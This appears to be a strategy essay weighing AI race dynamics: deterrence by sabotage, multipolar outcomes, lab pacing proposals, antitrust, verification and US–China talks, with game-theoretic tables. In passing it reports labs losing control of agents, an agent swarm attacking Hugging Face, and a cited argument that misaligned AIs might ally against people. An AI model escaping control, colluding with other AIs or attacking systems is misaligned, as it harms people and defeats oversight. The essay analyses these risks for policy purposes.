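Sabotage can prevent a breakthrough only if someone sees it coming. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. The United States and China each have many labs for the other to watch, and a spy who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it.

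False alarms could be as dangerous as missed breakthroughs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies would detect this 90% of the time if it were true and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it were not. A government that attacked after every alarm would then be wrong about 68% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without a policy of deterrence. They want states to begin with mild measures, so that a mistake does less harm, and to let rivals inspect their data centers. They also expect AI that improves itself to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis worries that it could take only days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden's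 estimates, in which several years of progress happen in one, are closer to Hendrycks and Khoja's view.

Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Suppose winning is worth 100 and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage leaves the racer 10 worse off than giving up, through wasted money and damaged equipment, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 91%. If sabotage leaves the racer 100 worse off, because it might lead to war, a chance above 50% is enough to deter. The threat is therefore most effective when sabotage is most likely to escalate.

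Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it deters nobody, because a country that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less money for research. Their reply is fair, but they are now defending MAIM as a way to slow the race rather than prevent it.

States also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose acting when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. But labs are automating their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross that line. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for automated research would work. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent.

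Hendrycks and Khoja note that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the power grid, while a lab that increased the share of its research done by AI from 80% to 90% might attract no attention. A country could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

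Deterrence by sabotage also requires countries to leave their projects vulnerable. Delaney writes that its supporters may want data centers in remote places and security below the highest level. Weak security would also help smaller states and criminals steal the models, which could put AGI in far more hands. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary measure for the years until states can verify one another's compliance with an agreement. It looks more plausible as a temporary measure than as a permanent system.

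### Whether several powers would last

Very fast growth could upset a balance of power that would otherwise last for generations. If two economies start out equal and grow at 3% and 2% a year, the faster one is about 1.2 times as large after 20 years. At 30% and 20%, it is about five times as large. Bostrom also considers a "second transition", in which a world with several AI powers later produces a single dominant one.

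The powers might merge instead. Companies could combine to share the cost of training, and states could form blocs. AI systems might also find reasons to cooperate. *Multipolar Scenarios*, Raemon and Dakara's index of forum posts, includes one arguing that misaligned AIs with conflicting goals might still ally against people. If so, having several AI systems would offer little protection.

Other forces favor a lasting balance. Followers can keep copying the leader, and the leader may stumble. A July 2026 RAND report argues that companies or countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding accidents and disruption. Two other RAND publications recommend building that ability now. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests combining it with mutual restraint and assurances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing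 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI infrastructure and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets AGI first.

A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack in order to prevent it. But building that resilience conflicts with MAIM, because infrastructure that can withstand an attack is also harder for a worried rival to sabotage. A government would have to choose which targets to protect and which to leave exposed.

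A settlement could be more stable than either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Advanced AI might make such agreements easier to monitor and harder to break, but they would be difficult to reach because states would have to trust them before that AI existed.

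If the chance of one power taking over is 3% a year, the chance of it happening within 50 years is 78%. The value of having several powers therefore depends partly on what kind of winner might eventually emerge. Fifty years would give people much more time to learn how to align superintelligence. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people might have much less influence over the result by then.

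### Comparing one winner with several

| | Single winner | Several powers | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Depends on one project, which may have cut corners to win | More projects can fail, but others may contain a failure | Labs have lost control of agents; the effect of having more powers is theory |
| Tyranny | Could be worldwide and permanent | Likely somewhere, unlikely everywhere | History shows that rivals can limit one another's power; whether AGI would change this is theory |
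| War | Most likely while rivals try to stop the winner | A continuing risk | History of wars between rival states; AI's effect is mostly theory |
| Sharing of gains | Depends on what the winner chooses to share | Lower prices, but possibly very low wages | Prices have fallen quickly; a collapse in wages is a prediction |

The evidence is strongest on how several powers could come to have AGI and weakest on how people would then live. Recent leads in AI have been short, and prices have fallen as rivals caught up. But no country has yet had an economy that didn't need human workers, so the arguments about wages and lost influence rely on economic reasoning and comparisons with horses and oil states. The case for a good single winner also has no precedent, since no state has ever ruled the world.

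The next table combines these judgments using invented numbers, on a scale where extinction or loss of control is 0 and the best possible future is 100. If there is a single winner, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a 25% chance of a tyranny worth 10, and a 60% chance of a good future worth 90. If several powers have AGI, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, including a war that destroys civilization, a 10% chance of a future worth 20 in which people lose most of their influence, and a 70% chance of a mixed world worth 70.

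| Assumption | Single winner | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 56.5 | 51 |
| The single winner's chance of becoming a tyranny is 40% | 44.5 | 51 |
| Several powers have only a 10% chance of catastrophe | 56.5 | 58 |
| Several powers have a 40% chance of leaving people with little influence | 56.5 | 36 |

With the original risks of catastrophe, a single winner is better only if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below about 32%. Supporters of a company or country will usually put that chance lower for their own side than its rivals would. They may therefore prefer several powers over a single winner unless they expect their own side to win. People who don't know which side will win have more reason to prefer several powers, provided they think war and the loss of human influence are avoidable.

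## Comparing the race with slowing down, alone or together

Whichever outcome people hope for, labs and governments have to decide how fast to go now. They have five broad options.

| Option | Who has to agree | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Nobody | Labs have the least time for safety |
| One lab slows down | That lab | Its rivals can pass it, sometimes within weeks |
| American labs slow down together | The labs, and probably the US government | Chinese labs can catch up |
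| The United States and China slow down together | Both governments | Each has to be able to check on the other |
| Everyone stops | Every country that could build AGI | The same, and people give up the benefits of AGI |

In 2026, people at the labs began asking for the third and fourth options, while Anthropic took small steps towards the second. Berkowitz reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which comes closest to the last option.

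### The plan for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Lab employees asked for it before their chief executives did. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from employees who wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement calling for such tools by mid-September. The tools matter because a company that has slowed down can't currently prove it, so its rivals have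 to assume that it hasn't.

Amodei proposed three steps in September:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
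3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

He considers the first step essential to the others because it lets outsiders confirm that a company is keeping its commitments. He ranks possible agreements under the third step by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

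Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is weaker if a lead in AI can grow by itself, because a few months of secret AI research might then change the balance of power, whereas a few hidden missiles would barely affect the balance between two large arsenals.

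In November, Amodei followed this with five principles for a US law. Lifland quotes and comments on them:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- During a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company can't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
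- The government paces the frontier. Amodei favors blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most specific of these. A lab's newest model is its best tool for building the next one, so keeping it out of that work temporarily interrupts recursive self-improvement. People can study how the new model behaves while older models continue the research.

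Lifland supports the first four principles but would control the pace of frontier AI development differently, by capping the computing power that labs use for AI research. He expects officials and companies to disagree about whether a model is too dangerous, because the science of assessing such risks is still immature. They could also disagree about how to count computing power, but it is probably easier to measure than danger.

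Mowshowitz points out that under the proposal, a company that obeyed the new law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. He and Amodei agree that the threat of lawsuits is useful but can't keep AI safe without regulation.

### What Anthropic's delays achieve

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the main reasons were to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said the company wasn't responding to any security incident and would extend the delay if necessary.

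As an experiment, Anthropic will also adopt a shorter waiting period of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI took over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In his model, the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Anthropic's research continued during the six weeks, so the company will have better methods when training begins.

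These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model, but they show why Anthropic and its critics describe the same delay so differently. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and he is right that it is for Anthropic, which could lose its place at the front. The benefit to everyone else is much smaller, partly because the other labs keep going.

Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait. He assumes, generously in his view, that AI will escape human control only after six more generations of Anthropic's models, and that nothing else will advance during each wait. Humanity would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He would be grateful for three extra months of life if the only alternative were going at full speed, but he points out that Anthropic could also abandon the project. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. In his view, anyone on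 track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

Häggström's position is called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have also defended it against Alexander's criticism. Raising awareness matters at least as much as stopping. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI was level with it, AGI might arrive almost as soon as before. But if a company worth more than a trillion dollars shut down its main project out of fear, voters and governments might take the danger much more seriously. Nobody has tried stopping alone, and the case for it depends largely on how other people would react.

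OpenAI has endorsed pacing too. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would also give them access, according to ABC News. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said his company could address safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

Evaluators can tell the public how fast a lab is moving, but they can't make it slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing depends on the company's fear of bad publicity, which may be weakest when the company thinks it is about to win.

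### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law generally bars competing companies from agreeing to produce less or hold back new products, because customers would pay more for less. An agreement among labs to train models more slowly could look much like such a deal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Leicht, in his interview with Singer, mentions the argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

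Altman is partly right that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption, since any lab can admit evaluators, improve its security or delay its own model without consulting its rivals. But the legal risk begins when a lab makes its delay conditional on its rivals' delays, and models of the race suggest that labs need to do this.

The blog Continuations argues that a joint slowdown would make every lab better off commercially. Businesses are years away from making full use of today's models, so racing to build better ones adds less and less revenue while its cost keeps rising. During a pause, revenue could catch up. If this is right, the labs would have a selfish reason to keep an agreement. But antitrust officials would also have a reason to be suspicious of it, because the law forbids competitors from raising their profits by agreeing to compete less. A government that wanted a slowdown would have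 to permit it explicitly, and could limit the permission to training and research so that the labs still competed on price.

### Is pacing a way to protect the leaders?

On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks, the former White House AI official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Berkowitz reports that Sacks also offered a second possibility, "an election-season psyop".

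Anthropic has partly passed this test, because a company that wanted only to burden its competitors would have no reason to delay its own training. But the steps were small, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The leading company benefits if all of them slow down together, because it keeps its lead.

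The proposals themselves are better evidence than anyone's motives. The waiting period would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly delay the leading companies. It would be strange for a leader to propose that if it wanted to keep newcomers out. Compulsory risk assessments and audits fit Sacks's suspicion better, because they burden small companies most. A law could avoid much of that burden by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

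### What the US government has done

In mid-September, Leicht said that President Trump had indicated he wasn't interested in pacing, and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. A slowdown would also be expensive for the country. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI and a record one third of American wealth depended on those shares. A president who slowed the labs might get the blame for a crash.

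On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as taking part, and reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

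In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Both descriptions can be accurate, since labs can have better oversight and still go as fast as before. If the accord became law, it could supply some of the penalties Karpf finds missing, but it would still need a separate limit on speed.

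The administration has been willing to hold back individual models. In the two months before the employees' letter, it restricted some frontier systems and released others selectively, with few published rules, Fortune reported. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government can therefore delay a release, but it would need other powers to slow the research a lab does with its own unreleased models.

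### Why the lead limits an American slowdown

Suppose every American lab agreed to slow down and Chinese labs didn't. According to Amodei, democracies could then slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. The table shows how this works if Chinese labs are seven months behind and advance at a steady pace.

| Speed of American labs | Time until Chinese labs catch up | American progress in that time | How far the slowdown has set American labs back |
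|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | None | 7 months |
| Half of today's | 14 months | 7 months' worth | 7 months |
| Three quarters of today's | 28 months | 21 months' worth | 7 months |

The labs can spend the seven months all at once or spread them over more than two years, but the total is the same. If they want to keep three months of their lead for safety's sake, they can spend only four. They could gain a little more time if Chinese labs depend on copying them.

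Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he also estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. An American slowdown could therefore provide a year at best, and only by using up the whole lead. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, and Anthropic wants the United States to avoid "squandering" its advantage. But those controls also make China less willing to negotiate, so they could allow a longer American slowdown while making a joint one less likely.

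Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the slowdown people need. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume their research, going as slowly as they could without losing.

Others think even Amodei asks for too much. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states its conclusion in its title and praises Trump's instincts about the race. The table suggests a narrower objection. A slowdown shorter than the lead would keep American labs in front but with a smaller margin for error, and nobody can measure the lead precisely enough to know when to stop slowing down. If the labs believed they were 11 months ahead and used up nine, but the true lead was seven, they would fall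 behind.

An American agreement could also fail domestically, because not every company supports pacing. Leicht warns that if even one major developer didn't go along, people would face almost as much risk as before. The lead that matters would then be the lead over that developer, and it could be a matter of days.

### What verification would change

If Chinese labs slowed down at the same rate as American ones, the gap between them would stay the same however long the slowdown lasted. The slowdown could then last as long as each side could trust the other to keep to it, or check that it did, rather than being limited by the size of the lead.

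The checks wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose both countries stop when American labs are seven months ahead, and one country secretly continues for three months before the other finds out. China's labs would still be four months behind if China cheated, and the American lead would grow to ten months if the United States did. Either outcome would be bad for the other country, but not disastrous.

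If AI made research five times as fast, three months of cheating would be worth 15 months of progress. Cheating could then leave Chinese labs eight months ahead, or American labs 22 months ahead. To limit the gain to three months' worth of progress, inspectors would have to catch the cheating within about 18 days. Countries that want an agreement therefore have a reason to develop ways to verify it before AI speeds up research much further.

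*Against racing to AGI* says inspectors might look for the huge clusters of computers that training a frontier model may continue to require. These are relatively easy to monitor, but more efficient algorithms could eventually let a developer do the same work with a smaller cluster that is easier to hide. Inspectors might also learn valuable secrets, so researchers are looking for ways to confirm that a lab is complying without revealing how its models work. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

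Catching a cheat is useful only if someone then acts on it. Economic sanctions are the obvious penalty, but a country that expected AGI to give it lasting dominance might accept almost any sanction. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to work.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have made a modest start. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence"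 where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On November 11, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The hotline could be valuable in a crisis. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese servers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent a military response. But the announced agreement doesn't limit anyone's research or let either country inspect the other's labs.

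A deal on how fast to develop AI looks distant, since China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing. Singer suspects the dismissal reflects the current rivalry more than a permanent position. He thinks China may reconsider as its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

Some Chinese researchers see the race much as their American counterparts do. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to match his own specialized programming skills within six months to a year (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He keeps working on it anyway because other companies would build such models without him. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he writes.

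Liu dislikes the race, but he doesn't trust the Americans who want to slow it either. Like Amodei, he fears that the wrong people will win, though the two disagree about who those people are. Liu imagines Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI, and expects a few companies to own most resources while everyone else makes do with feeble AI. He wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced models.

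### The case for cooperation

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. It starts with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then adjusts them for one argument at a time.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
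| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting more of the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second row, they reduce the value of a race between the two countries because solving alignment would prevent only one kind of catastrophe, a takeover by misaligned AI. Preventing coups, preventive wars, a gradual loss of human influence, or a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse would also take laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which better AI can't do much to speed up.

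They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether models are dangerous, which does little good if competition keeps a lab from stopping when a model fails. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face and let the testing continue. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI also slows safety research. That is partly true, but a slower race gives researchers longer with each model before the next one replaces it.

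Counting these dangers doesn't change the best choice, since racing still scores higher than holding back, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and 1 to 0 if it races. The best choice changes in the last two rows, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that the winner would get far enough ahead to dominate. They then raise the value of mutual restraint, because cooperating countries could solve problems together and would be less likely to go to war.

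The result is a stag hunt, a coordination game like the one in the RAND model when the danger is high. With the payoffs in the last row, a country should hold back if it is more than one third sure that its rival will:

q × 5 > q × 3 + (1 − q) × 1, which gives q > 1/3

They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, because only the order of the payoffs matters to their argument. But that order depends heavily on the final step. In the third row, a country gains nothing by racing alone but loses by being the only one to hold back, so it should still race if it has any doubt about its rival. The increase from 3 to 5 assumes that the two countries can cooperate well, and the paper leaves open how likely that is.

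Their best reply is that the likelihood isn't fixed. A country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so expecting a race can cause one. In 2025, they thought no real race between states had started, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They also list ways to cooperate that don't require anyone to slow down, such as developing safety techniques together or preventing terrorists from misusing AI. Cold War rivals cooperated in similar ways. The new US–China dialogue could start with these measures and build the trust that a limit on speed would require.

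### A worked comparison

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab values winning the race at 100, any other outcome that people survive at 60, and a catastrophe at 0. The lab considers three courses of action, and the chance of winning given for each assumes that no catastrophe happens.

- If it races, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and its chance of winning is 60%.
- If it slows down alone, the risk falls only to 18%, because its rivals race on, and its chance of winning is halved to 30%.
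- If the labs slow down together, the risk falls to 10% and its chance of winning stays at 60%. The delay costs 2, for benefits that arrive later.

The value of each is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the average value of the outcomes that remain:

- Racing: 0.80 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60) = 67.2
- Slowing alone: 0.82 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60) = 59.0
- Slowing together: 0.90 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60) − 2 = 73.6

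Slowing together is the best of the three and slowing alone is the worst. But no lab can choose to slow together. It can only try for a deal, and if the others break it, the lab may find that it has been slowing down alone. If p is the chance that the deal holds, trying is better than racing when:

p × 73.6 + (1 − p) × 59.0 > 67.2

This is true when p is above about 56%, so a lab that expects its rivals to cheat half the time should race, even though it would gain from a deal that everyone kept.

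The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Racing | Deal holds | Deal fails | Chance of holding that makes a deal worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 67.2 | 73.6 | 59.0 | 56% |
| Other surviving outcomes are worth 90 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 7% |
| Other surviving outcomes are worth 20 | 54.4 | 59.2 | 36.1 | 79% |
| The lab discovers cheating early | 67.2 | 73.6 | 65.6 | 20% |

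The value given to other surviving outcomes greatly affects the comparison. Someone might set that value at 90 because they trust the other labs, or because they think a world with several AI powers would be fairly good. Another reason is doubt about the danger of a Chinese lead, which Bauschard finds "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. People who count future generations may also choose a high number.

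A lab with as low an opinion of its rivals as Liu has of Anthropic might choose 20 instead. It would then need to be 79% sure that a deal would hold, and it is unlikely to trust its rivals that much. Distrust reduces the chances of an agreement by making failure look both worse and more likely.

In the last row, verification lets the lab detect cheating soon enough to resume racing with a 55% chance of winning. The value of a failed deal is then 0.80 × (0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 60), or 65.6, so the lab risks losing only 1.6 by trying. Better verification would probably also make cheating less common, so it would raise the deal's actual chance of success as well as lower the chance needed to make trying worthwhile.

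None of this helps if slowing down doesn't make AI much safer. With the original numbers, a joint slowdown has to reduce the risk from 20% to below about 17.6% just to make up for the delay. A lab that slowed down alone would have to reduce the risk to below 6.7%, which is hard while its rivals keep racing. For someone who barely cares who wins, slowing alone can still be the better choice at an 18% risk, because it beats racing once other surviving outcomes are worth more than about 92. A person with Häggström's priorities could therefore use the same formula and tell the lab to stop. A permanent stop by everyone would be better than slowing together if a world without AGI was worth more than 73.6 on this scale.

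A lab can reduce what it loses from a failed deal by promising to slow down only after the others have signed. If they refuse, it keeps racing and has lost nothing. Anthropic is taking roughly this approach to the 60- to 90-day wait, while Lifland wants the United States to pause first to convince China. Pausing first is worthwhile only if it makes a deal much more likely. If a conditional offer has a 10% chance of leading to a deal that holds, its value is 0.1 × 73.6 + 0.9 × 67.2, or 67.8. With the original numbers, pausing first would be worth more than that only if it raised the chance above 60%. If the lab could detect cheating early and return to the race, 28% would be enough.
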